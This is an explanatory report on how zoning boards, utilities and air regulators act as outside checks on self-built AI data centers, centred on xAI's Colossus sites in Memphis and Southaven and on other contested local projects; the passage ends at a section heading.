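# Local permits and utility approvals as outside oversight of self-built AI data centers

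## Which outside permissions a self-built AI data center still needs

An AI data center is a building or campus that holds tens of thousands of specialized chips and the equipment to power and cool them. Developers train large AI models there and run them for users. The largest sites draw around a gigawatt of electricity, enough for several hundred thousand American homes.

A developer can rent computing power on this scale from a cloud provider, a company that owns the chips and sells time on them, or it can build its own cluster by putting chips in a data center it owns or controls. A cloud provider could in principle ask what the machines are for and cut off service. A developer with a self-built cluster does not depend on a cloud provider, but it still needs approval from the city or county that controls the land, the utility that supplies electricity, the agency that regulates air pollution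 and, in some cases, an agency that must first study the project's environmental effects. These approvals were developed for factories and power plants and don't cover an AI model's behavior, but they still require someone outside the company to agree before the machines can lawfully run.

### What a cloud provider can see and refuse

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a cloud provider could probably tell a large training run from inference (running a finished model) and measure how much computing each job used. It could do this with information it already holds, namely billing records and basic technical data on how the hardware is running. Without access to the customer's code and data, it could not tell what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. The provider could also restrict a customer's access, as a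 bank can freeze an account.

Providers could do most of this, but US law has required little of it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, directed the government to make providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. It set no such duty for domestic customers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both administrations have proposed know-your-customer rules for the cloud, yet *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, still describes a glaring gap. Its example is Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used advanced Nvidia chips remotely through Amazon's cloud. This became known only when Reuters journalists went through Chinese procurement documents. Rules that extended to customers' encrypted data would face constitutional objections under the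 First and Fourth Amendments, which Lu (2025) examines in *Compute Monitoring*.

In practice, providers oversee their tenants at their own discretion. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rented all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had bought the AI developer xAI three months earlier. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, reproduces Musk's posts about the deal. Musk wrote that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they make sure Claude is good for humanity, and that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison adds that Musk himself presumably decides what counts as harm.

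That power also has limits. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the notice terms in Anthropic's October securities filing with SpaceX's earlier account. Under the terms in the filing, neither side can give notice before January 2027, and the notice period is then 90 days. SpaceX now earns more than half its revenue by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). That gives it a strong reason to keep both customers.

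A developer that owns its machines escapes even this imperfect check, because the usage records stay inside the company and no outside supplier can withdraw computing service. Heim and Egan raised this problem in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) and suggested that large technology companies might monitor and record their own internal use. Heim and colleagues argue more firmly that a company should not escape the rules by labeling its use internal. Either approach would give a regulator records to inspect but would not restore an independent party with the power to switch the machines off.

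### Who builds and who rents in late 2026

Two of the five leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They mainly rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies that own enormous amounts of hardware, and xAI builds its own campuses. On Epoch AI's median estimates, which have wide error ranges, OpenAI and Anthropic together used a little under half of the five developers' combined computing power at the end of 2025.

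Campus names don't reliably show who owns a data center. In Epoch AI's list of large data centers, Oracle owns OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, and Amazon owns the New Carlisle site that Anthropic uses. Meta both owns and uses its Prometheus campus. xAI owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic now uses it. The larger Colossus 2 serves xAI itself, the coding-software company Cursor, and Anthropic.

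Land, power and air rules apply to a data center campus no matter who uses the chips. Amazon needs permissions for New Carlisle just as xAI does for Memphis. As a tenant, Anthropic must also satisfy Amazon, while xAI needs only the outside permissions when it runs its own models on its own machines. The rules also affect tenants indirectly, because a county that cut off power to Colossus 1 would now stop Anthropic's computing there.

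### The approvals that remain

Details vary by state, and the table gives the usual pattern in the United States, with the Memphis-area authorities where they help.

| Approval | Who decides | What triggers it | How outsiders take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use | A city council, county board or planning commission; staff alone where the zoning already allows the project "by right" | A rezoning, a special or conditional use permit, a variance, sometimes a site plan | Public notice, written comments, a hearing, then an appeal to a board or court; very little where the project proceeds by right |
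| Grid connection | The utility and its power supplier, and often a state commission where the utility is privately owned. In Memphis: the city-owned Memphis Light, Gas and Water, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company | A request for a large new supply of electricity | Comments at public board meetings, or formal intervention in a commission case; the technical study usually stays private |
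| Air permit | A state or local agency applying federal and state rules. In Memphis: the Shelby County Health Department. In Southaven: Mississippi's environmental regulators | Turbines or engines that could emit more than set amounts; above 250 tons a year of one pollutant, a turbine plant generally needs a stricter federal-standard permit before construction | Comments on a draft permit, sometimes a hearing, an appeal, or a lawsuit against an operator without a permit |
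| Environmental review | The agency whose own decision the project needs: a federal agency under the National Environmental Policy Act, or a state or local one in states with a similar law, such as California | A federal permit, funding or land; in those states, a discretionary state or local approval | Comments where the agency seeks them, and a lawsuit over an inadequate study |

No single authority in the table reviews the whole project. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, just north of the Mississippi border, and its main power plant is just south of it. The plant burns gas in Mississippi and sends the electricity to Tennessee (Gaffney, 2026, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*). Memphis officials therefore have authority over the building, while Mississippi officials have authority over the plant's exhaust.

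If the utility is slow, a developer can also generate power on site and seek an air permit instead of the utility's approval. xAI did this because the grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's timetable. If the air regulator then decides that the generators need no permit, as happened at Southaven, the developer has power without waiting for either authority.

### Colossus in outline

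Many of the dates below come from the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), a letter from the group's lawyers. The NAACP is an opponent in this dispute, but the letter's account of the turbines is based largely on correspondence between xAI's side and Mississippi regulators.

- **June 2024.** xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, announced Colossus 1 in southwest Memphis, beside the historically Black community of Boxtown.
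- **Summer 2024.** xAI built the first phase in 122 days, a figure that comes from Glitchwire's *SpaceX and Anthropic Sign Compute Agreement*. Epoch AI puts the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips there by early September. If the 122 days ended around then, work had begun about a month before the announcement. For early power xAI brought in gas turbines, eventually as many as 35, and ran them without air permits.
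- **March 2025.** xAI bought the site for Colossus 2, in the Whitehaven district of Memphis.
- **July 2025.** The Shelby County Health Department permitted 15 turbines at Colossus 1, as Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, reported. In the same month an xAI affiliate, MZX Tech, acquired the Southaven site. Mississippi regulators agreed that portable turbines could run there temporarily without a permit, and the first arrived on August 1.
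- **December 2025.** xAI announced a third data center, in Southaven.
- **February 2026.** SpaceX acquired xAI, at an estimated combined value of $1.25 trillion. The Southaven plant by then had at least 27 turbines, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts. SpaceX renamed the AI business SpaceXAI, and in October Musk announced a further change, to SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).
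- **July 2026.** State regulators counted 69 temporary turbines at Southaven. Gaffney gives the plant's capacity as about 1,775 megawatts.
- **August 2026.** SpaceX had agreed to remove the 69 turbines, and Musk confirmed a fourth Memphis data center, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (2026).
- **November 2026.** Musk wrote that a new high-voltage link to TVA would bring Colossus 2 almost a gigawatt more. TVA had given no figure for it, and its last documented approval was for something above 100 megawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported the connection as official the next day.

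### Five things an outsider can obtain

Neighbors, advocacy groups, researchers and other governments want different things from these procedures. The possible results are information, a condition on the approval, a delay, a refusal and a penalty, and an outsider may get only one of them.

Information is the easiest thing for outsiders to get from approvals, because approvals create documents that they can read if public or otherwise request. The NAACP used public-records requests to get the Southaven emails, which show three turbines on site in August 2025, a plan for 17 by early September and a total of 27 in December. The research group Epoch AI uses permits to corroborate what it sees in satellite photographs, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. But outsiders may get this information late. According to the NAACP, neither xAI nor the state publicly announced the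 turbines, so residents learned about the power plant only after it was running.

A condition is a limit or duty that the holder must respect to keep the permission. Mississippi's letter of July 29, 2025 set two conditions for xAI's exemption: each turbine had to stay on a portable unit such as a trailer, and each had to leave within twelve months. The regulators also "implore[d]" xAI to run the turbines in a way that kept pollution down, but xAI would not have lost the exemption by ignoring that request.

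Delay can give opponents leverage because it can cost developers a lot of revenue. The energy-data firm Cleanview, which Gaffney cites, estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a month's delay to a thousand megawatts would cost about $800 million to $1 billion in revenue. But a procedure delays a project only if the developer has to stop and wait for it. xAI applied for its Memphis air permit about six months after the turbines had started, and the application did not delay the project. Construction is now very quick. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) puts the construction time for one new Memphis building at about five months and reports that SpaceX often finds the power supply during construction. At that pace, a mandatory wait of even a few months would add noticeably to the schedule.

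An authority can refuse an application only if it finds that the applicant hasn't met the fixed rules, or if it has the discretion to turn down an applicant who has. Community groups wanted Shelby County to shut down the Memphis turbines, but the county permitted all 15 that xAI's affiliate had applied for. Even a firm refusal rules out only one option, so a developer that cannot get grid power may still be able to burn gas or build in the next county.

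A penalty follows a violation and can be a fine, a court order to stop, or a duty to repair the harm. The same groups asked the county to fine xAI for its months without permits, but the county issued the permit over their objections. The NAACP then sued in federal court over Southaven in April 2026, after giving notice that it would seek an injunction, civil penalties and mitigation. By Cleanview's figures, 495 megawatts of computing could earn about $5 billion a year, so a fine would have to be very large to change a company's plans. An order to switch off the turbines would cost the company that revenue.

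## Land-use decisions: when a city or county can refuse a data center

Zoning ordinances divide a city or county into districts and list the uses that each district allows. Whether local officials can refuse a data center depends on the list for the site's district. If the list includes data centers, the developer may build by right, which means staff check the plans against fixed standards, such as height and distance from the property line, and must approve plans that comply. Otherwise the developer needs a discretionary approval, usually after a public hearing. Many older ordinances don't mention data centers, so staff have to decide which listed use comes closest. If they treat the project as a warehouse or light industry, they may be able to approve it without a vote.

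| Approval | When a developer needs it | How free the authority is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning, sometimes with a change to the long-range land-use plan | The district does not allow the use | Very free. An elected board acts as a legislature, and courts usually defer to it |
| Special or conditional use permit | The district allows the use only case by case | Fairly free, but the board must apply the ordinance's criteria and have evidence for its findings |
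| Annexation | The developer wants land outside a city to join it, often to get city water | Very free, though the developer may be able to build under county rules instead |
| Site plan review | The district allows the use, but officials must check the layout | Little. Officials must normally approve a plan that meets the standards |
| Building permit | Any substantial construction | Almost none. Staff check building and fire codes |

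The decision on whether land should hold a data center has usually been made before the site plan vote, though that vote can look like a decision on the whole project because it often comes last. In October 2026 the planning commission of Van Buren Township, near Detroit's airport, approved the site plan for a one-gigawatt Google data center. House (2026), in *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center*, calls this the last major permitting hurdle. Opponents who first turn up at that stage can ask for a better layout, but they are usually too late to contest the use of the land.

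### What Memphis and Southaven had to decide

xAI put Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux appliance factory that already had industrial zoning. Residents elsewhere have used zoning to keep data centers out, but that option was closed to Memphians, as ProPublica and the Memphis newsroom MLK50 reported. The city had no zoning rules for data centers either, according to the Tri-State Defender. xAI also sought no tax incentives, which would have brought the project before public bodies. The City Council therefore had no vote on whether Colossus 1 should open. Council member Yolanda Cooper-Sutton learned of it from the television news on June 5, 2024, Michigan Public (2024) reported.

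The Greater Memphis Chamber, the business group that recruited xAI, later mailed residents a card that listed nine agencies as having "regulatory oversight and authority" over the site. Two of them, the city utility and the state environment department, told ProPublica and MLK50 that they had no such authority. Five others described narrower roles, such as fire safety and zoning. Only the federal Environmental Protection Agency and the county health department clearly oversaw air quality and public health, which were residents' main concerns.

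The council did vote on a related land sale. xAI wanted to buy 13 acres of city land for $820,000 to build a plant that would recycle wastewater for cooling. An xAI executive said the company could build the plant on land it already owned but preferred to go through the public process, according to WREG, a Memphis television station. The council approved the sale, Hardiman reported in *Memphis City Council gives final approval to xAI land deal*. A refusal would have denied xAI a convenient site but would not have affected the data center's right to operate.

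In Southaven, xAI's affiliate bought the site of a former Duke Energy power plant. Zoning normally stays with the land when it is sold, so a company that puts new generators on an old power plant site may not need rezoning. Hundreds of people gathered in February 2026 to oppose 41 permanent turbines, and state regulators unanimously approved the turbines three weeks later. The Mississippi Free Press (2026), which reports these events and residents' complaints about noise, mentions no city zoning vote on the site.

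### What a board may weigh, and which conditions it may set

A board with discretion may consider how a project would affect the land and people around it, usually including noise, traffic, water supply and compatibility with neighboring uses. Pima County, Arizona, is drafting data center rules that cover cooling systems, noise levels and setbacks (Cree, 2026, *Pima County ponders tougher data center rules*). Boards may also consider whether local services could handle the project. When Saline Township in Michigan refused a data center in 2025, its treasurer said that the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that the fire department was not adequately prepared.

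A board normally cannot refuse a data center because of who will own it. For example, if it would accept a data center from Google, it cannot reject the same building because xAI will own it.

Conditions attached to an approval cover the same subjects. In Virginia, developers offer "proffers", written promises that bind the land once the board accepts them with a rezoning. The proffers for the Digital Gateway, a huge campus planned in Prince William County, capped noise at 60 decibels by day and 55 at night, measured at the edge of residential land. The caps did not cover construction or emergency generators during a power cut. Anyone relying on a noise condition should check for such exemptions, because generators may be the loudest machines on the site.

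The US Constitution adds a limit when a condition requires the owner to give up property or money. The Supreme Court built the rule in stages:

- In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the commission would let a couple build a larger beach house only if they let the public walk across their beachfront. It argued that the house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The Court struck down the condition because a path along the beach did nothing for that view. A condition must have an "essential nexus", or direct connection, to the harm that the project would cause.
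- In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), an Oregon city told a store owner who wanted to expand that she must give up land for flood control and a bicycle path. The Court accepted that these purposes were connected to flooding and traffic. But the city had not shown that its demand was in "rough proportionality" to the extra flooding and traffic her expansion would cause. In 2013 the Court applied both tests to demands for money.
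- In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a California county charged a man $23,420 for road improvements before he could put a manufactured home on his land. The county argued that the tests did not apply because its legislature had set the fee for everyone. The Court unanimously rejected that argument, but it left open whether a fee on a whole class of projects needs the same project-by-project justification.

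Under this rule a county could make a data center pay for a fire engine that its batteries make necessary, but not for a sports hall unrelated to the project. Ordinary limits on use, such as a noise cap, take neither land nor money, so they usually need only reasonably serve public welfare and be authorized by state law. Developers may also volunteer more than a county could lawfully demand, and many do to win votes.

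### Tucson: the city refused and the county site went ahead

Project Blue is a data center campus on 290 acres southeast of Tucson, Arizona. In June 2025 the Pima County supervisors voted 3–2 to sell the land to the developer, Beale Infrastructure, and to rezone it. The plan then depended on Tucson annexing the site and supplying it with reclaimed water. That August, after packed public meetings, the city council voted unanimously against annexation.

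Beale kept the land, stayed under county jurisdiction and switched to a cooling system that needs far less water. Kunichoff (2026) reports in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply across Southern Arizona* that by fall 2026 contractors had cleared the desert and drilled wells, and that Beale said the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028. State permits let the wells' owner take about 31 million gallons of groundwater each year. The council's refusal took city water out of the plan, but the site was outside the city limits and under the authority of the county, which had already approved the project.

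### Prince William County: a faulty advertisement undid the approval

The Digital Gateway would have put up to 37 data centers on roughly 1,760 acres of mostly rural land beside Manassas National Battlefield Park. An environmental group estimated its power needs at 3 to 6 gigawatts. The site lay outside the district the county had set aside for data centers, so the developers, QTS and Compass, needed three rezonings.

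Judge Raphael (2026) describes the board's decision in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley*. The planning commission and county staff both recommended refusing the rezonings, the staff partly because the developers had not submitted the buildings' exact footprints. The board heard more than 17 hours of public comment in December 2023. During the night the developers submitted revised proffers, which staff had no time to vet thoroughly. After 27 hours the board approved the rezonings by four votes to three, with one abstention.

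Neighbors lost an argument that the board had a legal duty to "listen to and consider" their comments at one hearing on the project, but they won a challenge to the newspaper notices for a later hearing. Virginia law required two notices at least six days apart. The board's clerk sent the first to *The Washington Post* but missed the deadline to confirm it, so it did not run. The board then placed three hurried advertisements and kept the hearing date, although one supervisor moved to postpone the hearing and advertise it properly. The text of the proposed ordinances also became available only five days before the hearing. In March 2026 the Virginia Court of Appeals held that these faults made the rezonings void from the start, even though some of the people who sued had spoken at the hearing.

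The board could have advertised again and held a new vote, but by then voters had removed the members who supported the project, a lawyer for the National Trust for Historic Preservation told Northern Virginia Magazine. All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026), which summarizes the magazine article, reports the lawyer's view that public opposition ultimately defeated the project. QTS ended the project in July 2026 and withdrew its appeal. The county's earlier change to its long-range plan, which favored data centers on the same land, remains in place, so a future board could consider a new application there.

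Opponents should check the notice before they argue about the project. In Virginia, they have only 30 days after the vote to sue over it, and they need a plaintiff with standing, usually someone who lives close enough to suffer a specific harm.

### Saline Township: a refusal that ended in a settlement

Saline Township, a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan, used its discretion to refuse a data center. On September 10, 2025, its board voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for the developer Related Digital. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that the developer and the landowners sued two days later.

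The plaintiffs accused Saline Township of exclusionary zoning, which means unreasonably keeping out a legitimate use of land. The township's ordinance included an industrial category that would have allowed a data center, but the township had not zoned any land that way. The complaint called the category "mere window dressing", according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. The township's lawyers warned that the case would be hard to win and the landowners would add a claim for damages. They also mentioned a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community in a zoning dispute, though the township attorney, Fred Lucas, had called such judgments rare.

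The board voted 4–1 to settle. Under the consent judgment, an agreement that a court enforces as its own order, Related Digital may build on 250 acres. It must limit noise to 55 decibels, use no water for cooling and restore the land if the data center closes. The company also agreed to repair neighbors' wells if its operations dried them up, according to WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025). One-time payments for fire services, farmland preservation and a community fund came to $14 million. Lucas called the deal "the lesser of two evils" and said the township would have had none of these protections if it had lost in court.

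The settlement also kept voters from blocking the project by referendum. In January 2026 the board formally rezoned the land as industrial, and residents sought a referendum on that decision. The board then changed the zoning back to agricultural. *Saline Twp Rescinds Industrial Zoning, Ends Data Center Referendum Path* (Sheldon, 2026) reports that the board's lawyer said the consent agreement governed the site regardless of zoning, and that a consent agreement is not subject to a referendum. Planet Detroit reported that a judge also refused to let a neighbor who objected to the settlement join the lawsuit.

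The campus is for Oracle and OpenAI. Builders had broken ground by June 2026 (Obando, 2026, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*). A month later, the estimated cost had passed $43 billion (Braddock, 2026, *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break for Oracle's $43B data center project*), making the $14 million about 0.03% of the cost. The township still had discretion over one request, a tax break worth $147 million, and granted one about a ninth of that size (Bridge Michigan, 2026, *Massive data center wins local tax break*).

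### Secrecy, lawsuits and state preemption

Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) between officials and developers delay when residents learn about a proposal and can respond to it. After Project Blue, Pima County put an expiry date on new NDAs, but older ones stayed secret because a legal analysis had reportedly concluded that the county could not change existing contracts. *Another secret data center* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that one of the older NDAs covered a previously unreported data center near the town of Sahuarita. County staff had spent months quietly evaluating a data center on 160 acres just west of the town under the name Project Gravel, which became public through a records request (Ferguson, 2026, *What is Project Gravel?*). In September 2026, the county supervisors extended the stricter policy to existing agreements, according to *Pima County to revise data center rules* (Cree,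 2026).

Developers also apply through companies whose names reveal little. The applicants for the Digital Gateway were GW Acquisition Co. and H&H Capital Acquisitions, and Project Blue's wells belong to Bobcat Tucson Water LLC. Real estate buyers commonly use such companies to keep sellers from raising their prices, but the companies also hide who will use the data center. When Saline Township settled, Related Digital was still describing its client only as a large, publicly traded American technology company. Residents had argued over the project for weeks without being officially told which company would use it.

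A lawsuit puts the most pressure on a small government, which may face years of legal fees and a damages claim larger than its budget. In August 2026, the developers of a 100-megawatt project on a former steel site sued the small city of Gibraltar, Michigan, over its one-year moratorium (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*). A town can reduce this risk by zoning some suitable land for industry before a developer arrives. Lucas thought Saline was in a weak position largely because it had no industrial areas, and that other communities might be better able to resist.

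A state legislature can preempt local zoning entirely, because cities and counties have only the powers their state gives them. West Virginia did this in 2025 with House Bill 2014, which bars counties and municipalities from enforcing zoning, noise and similar ordinances against data centers that the state certifies as "high impact". The bill gives the same protection to certified microgrids, which are local power systems that can supply these data centers. Residents who object to a certified project have no county hearing and must turn to state agencies or the legislature.

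### Moratoria, ballot measures and a count of blocked projects

Local governments have begun to close the gaps that earlier projects exposed. Many start with a moratorium, a temporary stop on new approvals while officials write rules. Pima County's supervisors voted three to two in September 2026 to adopt one for 120 days (Casanova, *Pima County supervisors approve data center moratorium*, 2026). That same month, Prince William County's board voted unanimously to end automatic approvals, so future data centers there will need a discretionary decision (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*). The board had refused a plan change for another campus in Gainesville in July, which shows how it might use that discretion (Potomac Local News, *Prince William Board Rejects Dulles South Data Center Proposal in Gainesville*, 2026).

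Memphis took up a moratorium in August 2026, more than two years after the Colossus 1 announcement. Its sponsor, JB Smiley Jr., acted after learning on social media that xAI was already building a fourth data center. *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk's xAI calls 'home'* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the proposal would pause new approvals but would not affect xAI's existing data centers. Word In Black (2026) reported that all 13 council members voted for it on the first full reading, although the Chamber urged them to reject it, and that passage requires three separate votes.

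On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news outlet Capital B. The measures restrict construction in various ways, and not all of them are bans.

The best-known tally of blocked or delayed projects comes from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs. It searches news reports, public records and the social media of opposition groups, then adds up the announced value of the affected projects. Its first count, to March 2025, found $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones, for a total of $64 billion. It added $98 billion for the second quarter of 2025.

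These figures predate the moratoria and ballot measures of 2026. They also measure conflict better than they measure how much computing power opponents prevented. Announced values are unreliable. The Saline estimate, for example, grew from $7 billion to more than $43 billion. Blocked projects may also come back. In September 2025, both Project Blue and Saline could have looked like local victories, but both are now under construction.

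### Whether refusals only move projects elsewhere

Critics of local control argue that a county board answers only to its own voters, so it has little reason to consider anyone else. Even if AI computing benefits the whole country, each county may prefer that another one host the data centers. If a county refuses, the developer can move elsewhere. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, told Northern Virginia Magazine that limited power and local opposition are pushing investment inland toward Texas and the Midwest. In Memphis, a Chamber official warned residents that the city must not lose xAI to neighboring Mississippi.

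Supporters of local control reply that the noise, the construction traffic and much of the strain on water fall on the neighbors, so the neighbors' representatives should decide whether to accept them. Local interests can drive approvals as much as refusals. Prince William County's former board chair said the county had expected about $65 million in data center tax revenue in fiscal year 2020 and now expects about $550 million. Revenue on that scale gives a board a strong reason to approve a project, whatever its effects elsewhere.

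Having to move also delays developers, even if it does not stop them. Landowners first approached the county about the Digital Gateway in late 2020, and the project ended in 2026 without a data center. An AI developer that needs a site with several gigawatts near existing fiber and customers cannot easily find another. Still, the critics are probably right about total computing power. Refusals would limit it only if so many counties refused that developers ran short of places with enough electricity, and the shift to Texas and the Midwest suggests that developers have not run short.

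When a well-staffed suburb refuses a data center, the developer may take the project to a county less able to evaluate it. Tim Cywinski of the Sierra Club's Virginia chapter told Inside Climate News that rural communities often lack the staff to analyze a data center's long-term effects.

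## Grid connection: what a utility can ask of a large AI customer

A developer with suitable zoning still needs electricity, and a large campus can need more than the local grid has to spare. The developer asks a utility for interconnection, in which the utility studies, approves and builds the connection. Utilities generally have a legal duty to serve customers in their area, so they rarely refuse a data center outright. But they can decide when the power arrives, what the customer must build or pay for first, and when the customer must use less.

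### The steps from application to energization

The order varies between utilities, and some steps overlap.

| Step | What the utility learns | What it may require | What outsiders can see or contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The site, the peak demand in megawatts, the start date, the ramp schedule (how fast demand will grow) and often the backup power | A study fee and proof that the applicant controls the land | Usually nothing |
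| Load study | How the new demand would affect lines, voltages and other customers | Upgrades to lines and substations | Usually a summary at most |
| Deposit and construction | Whether the customer can pay, and firm dates | Payment for the substation, plus security in case the customer leaves | Construction itself, and sometimes a state case over a new line |
| Contract or tariff | The maximum demand, and how much of it the customer can give up in an emergency | Minimum payments, exit fees and curtailment | Tariffs are public, but individual contracts are often secret or redacted |
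| Board or commission vote | Little that is new | Conditions on the approval | Comments at a board meeting, or formal intervention in a commission case |
| Energization | Actual use, from the meter | Compliance with the contract, backed by disconnection | Very little |

A tariff is a published schedule of prices and terms for a whole class of customers. A utility commits to supply firm power at all times but may cut interruptible power when supplies run short. Curtailment is a cut in a customer's power use on the utility's instruction, and customers in a demand response program agree to such cuts in advance. The utility has no engineering reason to ask what a data center's chips will compute.

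### What the Memphis studies required of xAI

The city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), distributes electricity that TVA supplies. xAI wanted 150 megawatts for Colossus 1 by the end of 2024. The Memphis coalition (2024), four community and environmental groups that opposed the request, told TVA's board that that much power could supply 100,000 homes and would make xAI MLGW's largest electricity customer.

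MLGW carried out a system impact study, which tests what a new load does to the existing network, and a facilities connection study, which identifies the equipment needed to connect it. MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts*, a fact sheet from July 2024, summarizes the results. The substation that had served the old Electrolux factory could supply 50 megawatts once MLGW added several circuit breakers. To reach 150 megawatts, xAI would need a new substation, $1.7 million of work on one transmission line, enrollment in a demand response program and approval from TVA's board.

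xAI had to pay for the upgrades. The work on the old substation cost $760,000, MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, told the City Council, as WREG reported. xAI also chose to build the new substation itself and hand over MLGW's portion on completion. These are small sums for a company installing 100,000 advanced chips, so the construction time mattered far more to xAI than the cost.

In a letter to TVA's board, the utility's general counsel said that federal law made the study results confidential (Sink, 2024). She added that MLGW expected no effect on other customers' reliability once the upgrades were in place, but opponents who doubted this could not check the calculations.

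### Two utilities that said they could not refuse

Sink also wrote that MLGW may not refuse service "which can reasonably be demanded and furnished". According to the utility's fact sheet, TVA could cancel its supply contract with MLGW if MLGW discriminated between customers. The coalition argued that MLGW's own board and the City Council should vote before TVA did. Sink replied that the law required neither vote.

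That left TVA's board, which votes on new loads above 100 megawatts. The president nominates its members and the Senate confirms them, so Memphis voters have no direct say. In earlier cases the board had considered whether TVA had enough generating and transmission capacity. The coalition argued that TVA did not have enough, and quoted an October 2023 notice in which TVA described a need for more generation and a more stable transmission system in western Tennessee. It estimated that xAI would widen the existing capacity gap by nearly 50%. It also cited the rolling blackouts of December 2022 and the TVA Act, which makes sales to industry secondary to supplying households.

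The board approved the 150 megawatts on November 7, 2024. Jeff Lyash, then TVA's chief executive, said afterwards that TVA could not deny MLGW's request, according to Louisville Public Media (2024). "We have an obligation to serve, so our answer will always be yes," he said, adding that TVA could decide when and on what conditions. But three months earlier, Sink had written that MLGW had made no request to TVA on xAI's behalf. Each utility cited the other's role, and neither thought it could refuse xAI.

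Opponents asked the board to reject the request, but if Lyash was right about the law, it could not do so. Asking for conditions was more likely to succeed. Sink urged TVA to approve the power only if xAI agreed to use less when the grid was under stress, and TVA did require a demand response program.

Outsiders also had trouble seeing what TVA had approved. TVA's meeting recap described the decision only as a firm power arrangement of more than 100 megawatts and did not name the customer (TVA, 2024). The name, "CTC Property LLC (xAI)", appears in the list of resolutions that TVA posts within a week of each meeting, after the board has voted. For its meeting of August 20, 2026, TVA scheduled a two-hour public listening session that ended at 11 a.m., and the board convened at 1 p.m. (TVA, 2026). Speakers had to register in advance and could comment on any subject, but they could not question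 TVA's witnesses or demand documents, which parties to a state commission case can usually do.

### How turbines filled the gap at Colossus 1

When Colossus 1 opened, it needed far more electricity than the grid was supplying. The technology news site Tom's Hardware reported that the data center had only 8 megawatts in July 2024 and that experts estimated 100,000 chips would need 155 megawatts. The cluster then doubled in 92 days, according to *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!*, a post on the trade site Energy Central. If the first phase finished in early September, the second would have finished around December. Doubling the experts' estimate gives about 310 megawatts, close to the 300 that xAI eventually requested from the grid.

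| Date | Grid supply | Estimated need | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 50 MW | 155 MW | 105 MW |
| Around December 2024 | 50 MW | 310 MW | 260 MW |
| May 2025 | 150 MW | 310 MW | 160 MW |

Estimates of how much power xAI needs are rough because the chips do not all run at full power all the time, but the supply figures are firmer. MLGW planned the 50-megawatt upgrade for August 2024, and on May 5, 2025 it confirmed that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts (MLGW, 2025). The *2025 xAI Update* (MLGW, 2025) divides this into 8 megawatts from the old substation and 142 from the new one.

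Gas turbines supplied much of the difference. E&E News' *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power ‘world’s largest supercomputer’* reported that they were already meeting part of the load when TVA voted. After the vote, xAI still had to finish the substation and line work before it could receive the approved power, which took until the following spring. A developer without turbines would have had to leave about two-thirds of the first 100,000 chips idle for months. xAI's turbines kept those chips running but added to air pollution.

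The second request, for another 150 megawatts, took longer. In January 2025 McGowen said it was uncertain "when or if" the power would be available (Fortune, 2025). By May MLGW expected to deliver it that fall if TVA agreed, and it later projected December 2025. xAI was already paying for a second substation, which was built before TVA decided. TVA's board authorized up to 150 more megawatts in February 2026, according to WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*. In its coverage of TVA's August 2026 meeting, the *Commercial Appeal*, a Memphis newspaper, put MLGW's combined supply to Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 at less than 160 megawatts, according to Voltgrid News. If that figure is right, little or none of the second 150 megawatts had arrived six months after the vote.

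### Curtailment and batteries

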